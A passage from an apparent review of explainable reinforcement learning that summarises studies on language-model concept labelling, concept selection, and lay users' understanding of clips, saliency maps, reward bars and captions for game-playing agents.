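|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 million | 500 | 100% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 83% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | 22% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 13% |

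A person could label 300 images in an afternoon, so the reduction alone removes most of the reason to replace people in the simpler tasks. GPT-4o was also a poor replacement in three of the five tasks. About 13% of its labels were wrong in the obstacle task and 30% in DoorKey, but around 80% in Boxing and nearly 90% in Pong.

The harder games required precise answers. In Boxing, GPT-4o had to give the fighters' positions to within 5 pixels, and in Pong it had to work out speeds and accelerations from several frames. But it also made mistakes on simple questions. In DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, which is not much better than guessing. Using more labels did not reliably help. In Boxing, the agent reached 34% of the best reward with 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels and only 22% with 3,000.

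An agent can earn a fairly high reward even when some of its concepts are wrong. The DoorKey agent trained on GPT-4o's labels earned 83% of the best reward while getting 31% of its concepts wrong. If it moved forward because g classified a shut door as open, an explanation could correctly describe the agent's decision but leave the reader believing that the door was open.

These error rates are for a model from 2024 and are probably out of date, since current models are much more capable. Newer models may still need the human work that went into the prompts. For DoorKey, the researchers had to explain that the red triangle was the agent, that an open door disappears from the picture and that the coordinates start in the top left corner. They also assumed somebody had already decided which concepts the agent needed.

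### Choosing which concepts to use

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates much of the decision about which concepts to use. Designers usually pick some concepts, train an agent, see how well it does and try again. The paper's method, Decision-Relevant Selection, chooses a few concepts from a long list of yes-or-no candidates by mathematical optimization, without a language model.

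The idea is that a concept is worth keeping if the agent would otherwise confuse situations that call for different actions. The program measures how different two states are by the largest gap between their Q-values for the same action:

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The program then chooses at most k concepts to minimize the total D of the pairs of states that an agent with only those concepts couldn't tell apart. The concepts should also distinguish at least 75% of the pairs in which the trained agent acts differently.

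Raman and colleagues illustrate the problem with four squares in a ring. The agent can step left, step right or stay, and earns 1 point for every turn that it starts on square 1 or 3. It should therefore stay on odd squares and leave even ones. With γ at 0.9, staying is worth 10 on an odd square and 8.1 on an even one, so D between an odd and an even square is 1.9. Between two odd squares or two even squares, it is 0. Suppose the program can keep only one of two concepts:

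- "The number is even" leaves square 1 looking like square 3, and square 2 like square 4. The total is 0 + 0 = 0.
- "The number is divisible by 3" picks out only square 3, so squares 1, 2 and 4 all look the same. The total is 1.9 + 1.9 + 0 = 3.8.

The program keeps the first concept. An agent that observes only whether its square's number is even can average 9.5 points, compared with 9.1 for one that observes only whether the number is divisible by 3.

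The researchers tested the method on a pole-balancing task, a grid game with a key and a door, Pong, Boxing and a simulation of insulin dosing for people with diabetes. The program could keep a quarter of the candidate concepts each time. When the agent received the correct value of every concept, the method beat three simpler ways of choosing concepts, including random choice, in every task except Pong. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 5% in Boxing to 159% in pole balancing. In the grid game, it kept concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which the two non-random methods left out. Choosing concepts took less than ten minutes, even in Pong, which had 228 candidates.

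Decision-Relevant Selection also matched a choice that people had made, though in a task without an RL agent. Researchers who train programs to recognize birds had picked 112 concepts by hand from a list of 312, and Decision-Relevant Selection picked the same 112. A much simpler method that favours concepts with the most variation picked them too, which makes the match less impressive.

Raman and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose through a poor choice of concepts. If ε is the largest D among the pairs that look identical, the loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)², which is 200 times ε when γ is 0.9. For the worse concept in the ring, the limit allows a loss of 380 points, although the agent can never expect more than 10. The limit is therefore too loose to help a designer much, and the test results are better evidence for the method.

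Those results measure reward, so they don't show whether the chosen concepts make sense to a reader. The program also needs a list of candidate concepts and a trained agent to supply the Q-values. People chose the features for these tests, such as the speed of the ball in Pong, and split each one at several values to produce candidates like "Ball Velocity X < -1". Language models have proposed concepts for image classifiers and could write such lists for agents too, but Raman and colleagues did not test this.

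## Do lay readers understand explanations that no expert wrote?

Programs can now select clips of an agent, calculate its expected rewards and write sentences about it with little help from experts. Lay readers understand some of these explanations much better than others. In a 2025 comparison of four methods, people who watched clips of an agent's past behaviour identified its goal about half the time, while people who saw a saliency map did no better than guessing. Many felt confident either way, so people's own reports of whether they understand an explanation are unreliable.

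### Ratings and tests

Ratings record what people think of an explanation, while objective measures test what they can do with it, and the results can differ in either direction. Alabdulkarim's explanations of the Crafter agent greatly improved people's predictions but hardly changed their ratings. In Frogger, people had more confidence in the frog when the commentary was longer, even though its moves were exactly the same.

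In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it changes what people do. Ratings can depend on who gives them and how the questions are worded. Researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it serves its intended purpose. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings alongside tests of behavior, partly to check whether people's confidence is justified. Someone with a firm but wrong idea of an agent may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation.

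Their proposed tests are easiest to follow in the small game they use as an example, in which an agent controls a soldier who protects a villager from skeletons:

| Test | Example question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will the soldier move? | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about a long task |
| Goal | Is the soldier protecting the villager or only hunting skeletons? | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
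| Sub-goal | Is the soldier heading for the bridge or the nearest skeleton? | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Which change to the map would make the soldier act differently? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| Teamwork | Does a person score more points when the soldier explains its moves? | A team may do well without any explanation |

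Researchers can also time people's answers, which gives a rough idea of the mental effort involved.

Each test rules out explanations that would give away the answer, so no single test can compare every method. For example, "I'm moving north to protect the villager" is a good explanation, but the first two tests exclude it. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or one that is told only the agent's next action. Without such a group, a high score may just mean that the task was easy.

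Some researchers now use both kinds of measure. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ask people to work out an Atari agent's next action from a simplified version of its policy, such as a decision tree. People also watch clips of the original and simplified agents and rate how much they trust each. Collecting both measures makes sense because one can't substitute for the other. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that a survey of user studies across explainable AI found often inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance.

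### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used the goal test to compare four kinds of explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- 1 point for every dot eaten
- 1 point for every power pellet eaten and every ghost eaten
- 0.5 points for every step survived
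- −0.5 points for every step survived, so that the agent tries to lose a life quickly

The fourth goal makes no sense to a human player. The researchers included it because people who debug real agents need to recognize irrational behaviour too.

They took 20 moments from the game and explained each one for all four agents, which made 80 questions for each kind of explanation. Each question received five answers, for 400 answers per kind and 1,600 in all. The 100 participants were native English speakers in North America and the UK, and most finished in about 15 minutes. Each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation, by choosing one of the four goals.

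The first kind of explanation was a clip of what the agent had done in a similar situation. The second was a summary in words of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, with a chart. The third named the agent's next action, and the fourth was a SARFA saliency map.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past clip | 53.0% | 44 |
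| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | about 5 |

With 400 answers, the standard error for guessing is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points, so people who guessed every time would usually score between 21% and 29%. Scores with the clips were far above that range, and scores with the summaries were also above it. Scores with the next action named or a saliency map shown fell inside it, so there is no good evidence that either explanation helped.

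This calculation treats the answers as independent, but each person gave four answers for each kind of explanation. Someone who misunderstood the saliency maps may have got all four wrong for the same reason, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. Counting people instead of answers avoids this problem. With the clips, 44 people got at least three questions right, compared with about five expected from guessing. With the summaries, 87 got at least one right, compared with about 68 expected from guessing, but only nine got three or more.

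Most of the summaries' advantage came from one agent, whose goal was to lose a life. People recognized it 50.5% of the time because it was the only agent that expected negative rewards. Their accuracy for the other three agents averaged about 30%, which is close to guessing. To tell those three apart, people had to work out what each agent was rewarded for from the size and timing of its rewards.

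The clips worked for every goal, but not equally well. People correctly identified the agent that went after power pellets and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The two may look the same in a few seconds of play, since an agent that clears the maze of dots will also run into power pellets. Towers and colleagues found that clips were least reliable when two goals led to similar strategies.

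People who learned only the next action were most accurate on the agent that was trying to survive, answering 46.5% of those questions correctly. But they chose "survive" for 144 of their 400 answers, although it was correct for only a quarter of the questions. The researchers suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

The errors with saliency maps had a different pattern. The most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, people most often thought that the goal of the agent trying to lose a life was to eat dots. Random guesses would have been spread more evenly, so people were probably reading something into the maps that wasn't there. The researchers' explanation is that a map can only help if people and the neural network treat the same parts of the picture as important for a given goal.

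### Confident and wrong

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They also rated each kind of explanation as a whole, including how well it helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | "Confident" or "very confident" answers | Accuracy of those answers | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past clip | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
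| Summary of expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants were confident about more than half of their answers, and only 38% of those answers were right. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the clips, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the next action, "very confident" answers were right 21% of the time.

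A researcher who relied on people's ratings would have badly misjudged the explanations. People felt that naming the next action helped them understand the agent's goal almost as much as watching a clip did, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower. They rated the reward summaries lowest for confidence, ease and understanding, yet the summaries came second for accuracy. People may have mistaken understanding a simple sentence, such as "The agent will move left", for understanding the agent.

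People's backgrounds made little difference to their accuracy. Age, gender, education and knowledge of AI and Ms. Pac-Man together accounted for about 22% of the variation, and the researchers concluded that none of these characteristics predicted who would do well. The total time people took was also only weakly related to accuracy. Correct answers took longer than wrong ones only when people had been told the next action, perhaps because they needed time to imagine how a single move could serve each goal.

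Participants in the study answered only four questions per explanation, several found the instructions or the explanations confusing, and the researchers did not check whether participants were still paying attention halfway through. Better instructions might have raised the scores of the reward summaries in particular, because these were the most technical of the four kinds of explanation.

### Why the clips did best

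The clips probably did better because they showed the behaviour that people had to identify. Someone who sees Ms. Pac-Man chase a ghost can choose "eat ghosts" without knowing anything about rewards or neural networks. The study had no group that watched randomly chosen clips, so five seconds of ordinary play might have worked just as well as clips of similar past moments.

The test also suited some explanations better than others. A saliency map or a named action explains one move, but an agent pursues a goal over hundreds of moves. SARFA's maps had helped chess players when the question was about a single move. Towers's clearest reward summaries of Breakout described breaking bricks, but a summary that mentioned eating ghosts would have given away the answer here. People therefore received only the amounts and times of rewards, which is roughly what a program can provide without any information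 about the game.

Recognizing an agent's goal is only part of understanding the agent. The clips of Greydanus's Breakout agents showed what both were trying to do, but not that one relied on hidden hints.

### Earlier tests of reward bars and diagrams

Lay readers had done better with an agent's value estimates in earlier studies, where each estimate had a name. In 2019, Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people from Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of the participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours, so most were familiar with this kind of task.

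The agent made 14 decisions, each time choosing one of four areas of a map to attack. Each time, participants first predicted its choice, then saw what it did, along with whatever explanation their group received. At the end they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps did significantly better than those who saw neither, perhaps because the two kinds of explanation helped people notice different things. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent expected large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. This was a real flaw in its estimates. The agent had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and its estimates still allowed for such accidents after the random moves had stopped. Another 15 participants,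 ten of whom had seen the saliency maps, noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die.

It's impressive that people with no AI training could find a fault in an agent's value estimates, but only eight did. The explanations also didn't consistently help people predict what the agent would do. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, people could get the right answer just by choosing the enemy with the lowest health, but some of those with more information tried to use all of it. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

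Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test of reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combining the bars with the important moments that HIGHLIGHTS selects. They trained agents with different priorities to drive on a motorway and to play Pac-Man. One driving agent, for example, earned the most for speeding up, and another for keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or whether it had no preference.

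The motorway study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159, after the researchers removed people who rushed or failed an attention check. Everyone read a plain-language explanation of Q-values and passed a quiz. They then saw either moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS or randomly chosen ones, with or without reward bars.

The bars significantly improved people's judgements in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall. It may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together, as with a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars for HIGHLIGHTS moments judged this agent correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars for random moments. Without bars, the figures were 26% for HIGHLIGHTS moments and 18% for random ones. The difference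 between 55% and 44% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between people with and without bars is much larger.

People with bars did better even though they saw less of the agent's behaviour, in still pictures rather than short videos. Septon and colleagues admit that the task may have favoured the bars, since people had to say which reward mattered most and the bars display that. Clips had a similar advantage in the goal test. The ratings again did not reflect the benefit, as people in the Pac-Man study were about as satisfied with the HIGHLIGHTS videos as with the bars, although the bars led to more correct answers.

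Unlike the reward summaries, the bars have labels such as "eating ghosts", so a lay reader doesn't have to work out what the agent expects to be rewarded for. Designers have to supply those labels, so the good results for reward bars are evidence only for explanations that need a little human knowledge.

*Why? Why not? When?* provides more evidence about effort than about understanding. Its tool, PolicyExplainer, draws a diagram of the conditions that led an agent to an action. Ten computer science students compared these diagrams with sentences produced by Hayes and Shah's method, for an agent that drives a taxi around a small grid. They rated the diagrams as significantly easier to understand, more trustworthy and less tiring. They took an average of 40 seconds to understand the answer to a "why" question with a diagram and 98 seconds with text. The average for text leaves out abandoned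 trials, so the real gap was larger.

When the students finished a trial, they interpreted the explanation correctly with either format, so the sentences were tiring to read but not misleading. PolicyExplainer also helped the students make sense of a robot that its designers had trained to be cautious, so that it carried only one box at a time even though it could hold two. The three HIV researchers who tried the tool also interpreted its explanations correctly, though one asked for more notes for people who don't know computer science.

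This is encouraging for domain experts, but it is weak evidence about the general public. The students knew computing, an experimenter was there to help, and nobody had to predict what an agent would do. The tool also works only if the agent's input is made up of features people can read, such as the number of infected cells.

### Explanations during a shared task

In most of these studies, people had time to think about the explanations. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations while people were busy working with an agent in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make onion soup in a cramped kitchen.

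The agent's policy has two levels. The upper level chooses a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and the lower level makes the moves. Each explanation states the current subtask, so it comes directly from the agent's decision. People still had to name the 12 subtasks and write the sentence patterns. In early trials, the agent switched subtasks so often that the constant messages confused people. The final system therefore sent messages only at useful moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and at most once every six seconds.

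Thirty-eight people played four short rounds each. The agent was silent for 14 of them, sent text messages to 14 and spoke its messages aloud to 10. Teams scored 114 points on average with explanations and 125 without, but teams with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points a round compared with 4.6. Neither difference was significant. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, so it leaves open whether the messages helped. It also leaves open whether people who rarely play games would have found them more useful, since most of the players were experienced gamers.

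The messages did affect how people felt about the agent. On a seven-point scale for their bond with it, people gave the silent agent 4.65, the agent with text messages 4.26 and the talking agent 3.23. The talking agent's score was significantly lower than the other two. One person who had played with the silent agent wrote, "I think we became friends."

Fernandes and Sardinha blame the way the agent chooses its subtask again at every step, so that it could announce it was fetching an onion and then go for a plate. The announcement was true when the agent made it, but people took it as a promise. They could overlook such changes when the messages were in text, which one participant noticed only in the last round, but a voice is hard to ignore. The voice's quality also varied between web browsers, which may have put people off.

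### The same explanation in different words

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) separates the wording of an explanation from its content. It uses an automated planner, which calculates a plan from stated rules and goals, rather than a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error.

In one study, 131 lay people planned a family's afternoon. They had 19 goals to choose from, each worth a number of points, but many of the goals clashed. For example, cooking dinner might be impossible if the children had to get to a sports match. Participants had 15 minutes to find the combination worth the most points, and could ask the system why a goal was missing from the plan or what they would have to give up to include it.

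The same program worked out the conflicts for everyone. Sixty-five people chose questions from a fixed list and got answers from simple templates. The other 66 could ask questions in their own words, and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, turned the program's findings into conversational replies.

The two groups did almost equally well. Out of a possible 27 points, the average score was 20.5 with templates and 20.8 with the language model. Nine people in the template group and ten in the language model group found the best plan. But people who used the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Conversation made the task feel easier without clearly improving the results, so a study that collected only ratings would have overstated its benefit. This study had no group without explanations, but an earlier one had found that explaining conflicts between goals worked better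 than explaining nothing.

People with the language model asked 11 questions on average, compared with 23 in the template group, but they could cover more with each one. For example, if someone asked whether there was room for anything else, the system checked every remaining goal. In the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, which wasn't true of the template group. The researchers see this as a sign that the conversations helped people who used them fully, though keener participants may have both asked more questions and tried harder.

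In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions and made little use of the explanations. The researchers therefore had the language model suggest up to three questions at a time, and about 62% of the questions asked in the main study came from these suggestions.

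## What is lost without expert knowledge, and where it comes back in

The clips that did best in the goal test had no captions. An earlier survey by Towers suggests that people would have liked them more with short descriptions by someone who knew the game. The survey is the most direct comparison available, because participants rated the same kind of clip with and without a person's descriptions.

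### The same clips with and without captions

Twenty-six university students volunteered for the survey, which took about 20 minutes. They saw moments from Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, with five kinds of explanation. One was a clip of a similar past moment. The Skill Explanation was a clip of the "skill", or stretch of behaviour, that the agent seemed to be in the middle of, and the Plan Explanation added a short description of the skill to that clip. The other two were saliency maps, one made with Greydanus's blurring method and one with Grad-CAM, an image-recognition method that shows which areas of the image push the network towards its chosen action.

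Towers wrote the captions by watching examples of each skill and noting what the agent was doing. This took little work, since a game may have only three or four skills. A full plan also describes how the agent moves from one skill to the next, but participants saw only the caption for the current skill because the program couldn't predict the next one.

Participants rated each explanation on whether it helped them understand the agent, had enough detail, was satisfying and let them predict the next action.

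| Explanation | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Skill clip with a caption | 4.0 |
| Similar past clip | 3.5 |
| Skill clip without a caption | 3.3 |
| Saliency map (either kind) | 2.5 |

Grouping the agent's behaviour into skills did not make the clips more popular than clips of similar moments, but adding captions raised their average score by 0.7 points.

Participants also compared explanations in pairs. Towers reports that they preferred his three kinds of clip to the saliency maps 83.3% of the time on average, and that all of them preferred the captioned clips to either map. These percentages probably come from very few people. Towers doesn't give the number of judges for each pair, but every figure in his chart of preferences is a multiple of one sixth, such as 17%, 50% or 67%, which would fit six judges. Twenty-six judges couldn't have produced 17%, because four out of 26 is 15%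 and five is 19%.

If six people voted, the captioned clips beat the similar past clips by four votes to one, with one person undecided. Five people choosing at random would give the captioned clips at least four votes about 19% of the time. The unanimous results against saliency maps are stronger, because six people choosing at random would all pick the captioned clips only once in 64 tries. Towers did not compare the skill clips with and without captions directly, but inferred the effect of the captions from how each version did against the other explanations. In his text, Grad-CAM beats similar past clips by 63% to 17%, but his chart shows the reverse.

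The ratings are therefore better evidence for captions than the preferences are, but they are still opinions. Towers's later goal test didn't include captioned clips, so it is unclear whether captions help people understand an agent or only make the clips more satisfying to watch.

### How a person and a program divide up a game

Each caption describes a whole group of clips, so it is useful only if those clips have something in common. Towers compared the program's groups with ones he made by hand from the same four games of Breakout. He based his groups on three skills: waiting for the ball to drop, moving left to hit it and moving right to hit it.

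To measure how alike two clips are, he adapted the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find matching stretches of DNA. It fills in a table of scores, H, with one entry for each pair of positions in the two lists of actions:

H(i, j) = max [H(i − 1, j − 1) + s, H(i − 1, j) − 1, H(i, j − 1) − 1, 0]

Here s is 1 if action i in the first clip matches action j in the second, and 0 otherwise. The two middle terms let the program skip an action in either clip, subtracting 1 from H for each skip. The alignment score is the largest H in the table divided by the number of actions in the shorter clip.

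Suppose one clip is "stay, left, stay, left" and the other is "stay, left, right, stay, left". Skipping "right" lines up the other four actions, so the largest H is 4 − 1 = 3 and the score is 3/4, or 0.75. Pairing two actions that don't match subtracts nothing from H, so even unrelated clips can score well above 0. The important question is whether clips from the same group score higher than clips from different groups.

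Towers averaged the score over 200 random pairs for each combination of groups:

| Who made the groups | Pairs from the same group | Pairs from different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Towers | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.33 to 0.41 |
| The program | 0.49 to 0.78 | 0.44 to 0.64 |

The two ranges overlap for the program's four groups but not for the hand-made ones. Only one of the program's groups clearly stood out, with a score of 0.78. The clips in another group matched the clips in that group better (0.64) than they matched each other (0.60). The hand-made skills were also more consistent in length. Towers concludes that three of the program's groups lacked a distinctive sequence of actions and may also have lacked a common purpose. He finds this partly unsurprising because the program doesn't take the agent's actions into account.

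The comparison favours the hand-made groups, however, because Towers defined two of his three skills by the direction of movement, and the score compares movements, not purpose. Moving left and moving right to hit the ball serve the same purpose, but pairs of those clips had the lowest score, 0.33. The result also comes from one agent playing one game, with one person's labels. A caption has to describe what the agent does, and the result is still good evidence that this is hard to do for the program's groups.

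This makes the high ratings for captioned clips harder to explain, because Towers used the same grouping program for the clips in his survey. He suggests people may value seeing what the agent might do next so much that they overlook flaws in the grouping. People may also have found a caption satisfying even when it didn't fit the clip.

Newer programs can find groups that people recognize. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) presents one that splits recordings close to the true boundaries between subtasks. But it learns from demonstrations by people who already had those subtasks in mind. An agent that learned by trial and error may not divide its task the same way.

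### When the reader has to know the game

An explanation made without an expert may leave more work to the reader. Before the survey, Towers's participants rated their knowledge of each game from 1 to 3. The ratings averaged 2.5 for Breakout and 2.3 for Space Invaders but only 1.3 for Seaquest.

The saliency maps also got their lowest ratings in Seaquest. Compared with the other two games, ratings fell by 0.2 for Grad-CAM and 0.25 for the blurring method. Ratings for captioned clips fell by only 0.1, and ratings for uncaptioned skill clips rose by 0.25. Towers argues that the maps did worse because readers have to work out for themselves why the marked areas matter, which is hard in an unfamiliar game.

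This is plausible, but the differences are small. Ratings for similar past clips fell by 0.15, almost as much as those for Grad-CAM. Participants also saw only one moment per game for each kind of explanation, so one confusing picture could have lowered the average. Towers himself says the pattern needs more research.

Knowing Ms. Pac-Man didn't noticeably help people in the goal test, but that result combines all four kinds of explanation, so knowing the game could still have made a difference with saliency maps. One participant complained that the maps were "much harder to discern without movement or the wider context".

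### What people supply for each method

The main methods require very different kinds of work from people. The middle column of this table lists what someone has to prepare for a new task, besides the agent and its rewards.

| Method | What people supply beforehand | What the reader must know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers built from predicates (Hayes and Shah) | Predicates, names for actions, sentence patterns | Everyday terms for the task |
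| Charts of a policy (CAPS) | Predicates and the code to test them | How to follow a chart |
| "Why not" answers (Madumal's team) | Variables and a causal diagram | What each variable is for |
| Learned causal diagrams (CausalXRL) | Variables that experts define | The game and how to read the diagram |
| Important moments (HIGHLIGHTS) | Nothing, or a measure of similarity | The rules of the game |
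| Similar past clips | Nothing | The rules and the agent's possible goals |
| Captioned skill clips | A description of each skill | Little beyond the caption |
| Saliency maps | Technical settings | The game and what the marks mean |
| Reward bars | A separate, named reward for each source | What an expected reward is |
| Chance of success | A definition of success, names for actions | What a percentage means |
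| Influences in words (Alabdulkarim's team) | Reward names, descriptions of events, a simulator | Everyday terms for the task |
| Summaries of predicted rewards | A prompt, usually with the rules | What a time step is |
| Agents that use named concepts (*LICORICE*) | A list of concepts, and labels | What the concepts mean |

Even the methods described as needing "nothing" rely on choices by people who understand neural networks. To make the Grad-CAM maps, Towers had to choose one of three layers in the agent's network. The first marked small details, such as the ball in Breakout. The second also marked larger areas, such as the bricks, and the third marked areas at the edges with no clear meaning to a person. He chose the second partly because its marks were easier to see, but another layer would have given a different explanation of the same decision.

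The researchers who test an explanation may also supply knowledge. Amir and Amir taught their participants the rules of Ms. Pac-Man before showing them any clips, and Septon's team explained Q-values. In the goal test, Towers and colleagues told people how each kind of explanation worked and removed those who failed questions about the task. They also described the four possible goals to everyone, so participants could choose an answer such as "eat energy pills and ghosts" without having to come up with it themselves.

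In the test, people could often match an uncaptioned clip to one of four descriptions. Someone who sees an unfamiliar robot at work has no such list and may find it much harder to identify the goal.

Some inputs come from earlier technical projects. For Boxing, the correct labels in *LICORICE* were available only because other researchers had worked out where in memory the game stores each fighter's position. Someone explaining a new game would have to repeat that work or label the images by hand.

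### Do the words have to come from a person?

An explanation in words can arguably never be free of human knowledge, because readers understand only words they share with whoever is explaining, and their words come from people. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems need symbols people understand if they are to explain themselves, whether or not the systems reason with such symbols.

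*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes explanations that point to something both sides can see from symbolic ones, which need a shared vocabulary. Saliency maps and clips are close to pointing, and captions are symbolic. People tend to develop words even for things they could point at, because words are more compact and take less effort to understand. That is a good reason to expect people to like captions, as Towers's participants did.

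The argument is right that words come from people, but those people don't have to be experts on the task. Programs can now do some of the work of finding a suitable word, some of connecting it to the agent's data, and some of deciding whether it is worth mentioning.

Language models can often name the relevant concept. In *CDE* (2025), Mao, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instruction "Open the microwave door" and asked which objects a robot would have to interact with. It answered "microwave door handle". The only human input specific to the task was the instruction, which the robot's owner would have to give anyway. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the knowledge in language models as a promising source of concepts that nobody has to label by hand.

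Connecting the word to the data is harder. In Mao's system, a second model outlines the handle in the robot's camera images. The outlines contain errors, so the robot learns to reproduce them as hints instead of treating them as correct input. In simulated tasks, this usually worked better than giving the robot the outlines directly. *GRAIL* (2026) addresses the same problem for relations such as "left". It replaces hand-written definitions with a language model's general knowledge, then adapts that knowledge to each game, because even a word with a clear English meaning may not match what counts in a particular game. For example, GPT-4o often mislabelled the door in DoorKey, even though "open" is a common word.

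The program that Raman and colleagues built can decide which words matter, but only from a list it receives.

Explanation is harder when the agent relies on something that has no name. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent that plays Go using numbered, unnamed concepts. The agent normally won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program. One concept, C16, was active in 15.4% of positions. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves in those positions with random legal ones, it won only 51.8% of its games. This shows that the agent's choices in those positions mattered, but it doesn't prove that C16 stands for a single idea, because playing at random that often would hurt most players. Telling a reader that the agent chose a move "because of C16" would not explain the choice.

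Programs can also find unnamed concepts efficiently. *AnyBottle* (2026) presents a method for image and text classifiers, not RL agents. It builds a short list of useful concepts from a pool that another program has found without labels, repeatedly adding the concept that best accounts for the classifier's remaining mistakes. Nobody has to annotate the concepts, and a short list is easier for a person to inspect, but each concept needs a name before it can be used in a sentence.

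The reader could supply that name by looking at a dozen positions in which C16 is active and naming what they have in common, such as "a group under attack". For Go, this would probably take a player, but for many household tasks it wouldn't take an expert. The name would still need checking. *Private Etymology* (2026), an essay on symbols that people and AI systems develop together, argues that calling a symbol shared requires evidence that both sides have taken up its meaning, not just a definition from the AI. For C16, a simple check would be whether readers who know the name can pick out new positions in which the concept is active.

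### Work done once and work repeated for every task

A method's reliance on experts depends partly on how often it needs them. An RL expert can choose a network layer for saliency maps once and use it for every agent with the same kind of network. Sentence patterns can also be reused if the questions stay the same. Each task usually needs its own predicates, causal diagrams and reward names. The agents in *LICORICE* needed 4 to 12 concepts per game, and a new game would need a new list of concepts and new labels.

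Language models reduce the work that has to be repeated for each task, because their general knowledge carries over. Changing the rules and sample answers in Towers's prompt for a new game takes a few minutes, whereas his captions required someone to watch examples of every skill.

Even such a small contribution can introduce an error. Towers's prompt for Ms. Pac-Man correctly stated that the agent gets a point for eating a dot, an energy pill or a ghost, but both sample answers mentioned only dots. Given this prompt, GPT-4o described the agent as eating dots in all four of its summaries for the game. The predictions didn't show where the points would come from, so a summary might have mentioned a dot when the agent was about to eat a ghost. Someone who knew the game could have corrected the samples in seconds, but only after noticing the problem.

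General knowledge is also less useful for a task that few people have written about. Ms. Pac-Man's rules are easy to find, but a language model can't correctly describe how a particular factory has connected its pumps without being told. A company with one plant would need its engineer to describe it only once, as someone did for the water tanks in TalkToAgent. But a company that builds a different plant for every customer would need an engineer to describe each one.

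## Are the explanations true of the agent?

An engineer who reads that a running pump is off will probably notice the mistake, but a lay reader probably won't. When a program explains an agent directly to lay readers, no expert writes or reads the explanation, so no expert is there to catch errors. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that lay people in its studies tended to struggle to spot facts that a language model had made up.

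An explanation can misstate what an agent does, for example by saying that the corridor robot goes left when it goes right. A recording is enough to catch this error. An explanation can also describe the behaviour correctly but give the wrong reason for it, as when a viewer thinks a Breakout agent is following the ball although it is relying on hints. Catching a wrong reason requires an experiment, in which someone changes what the agent is supposedly responding to and checks whether it acts differently.

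### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

A Breakout player who clears a narrow tunnel through the bricks can send the ball through it to hit the top rows. One of the best-known claims about trained agents was that they learn to aim at such tunnels. Saliency maps seemed to support this claim because they strongly highlighted the tunnel.

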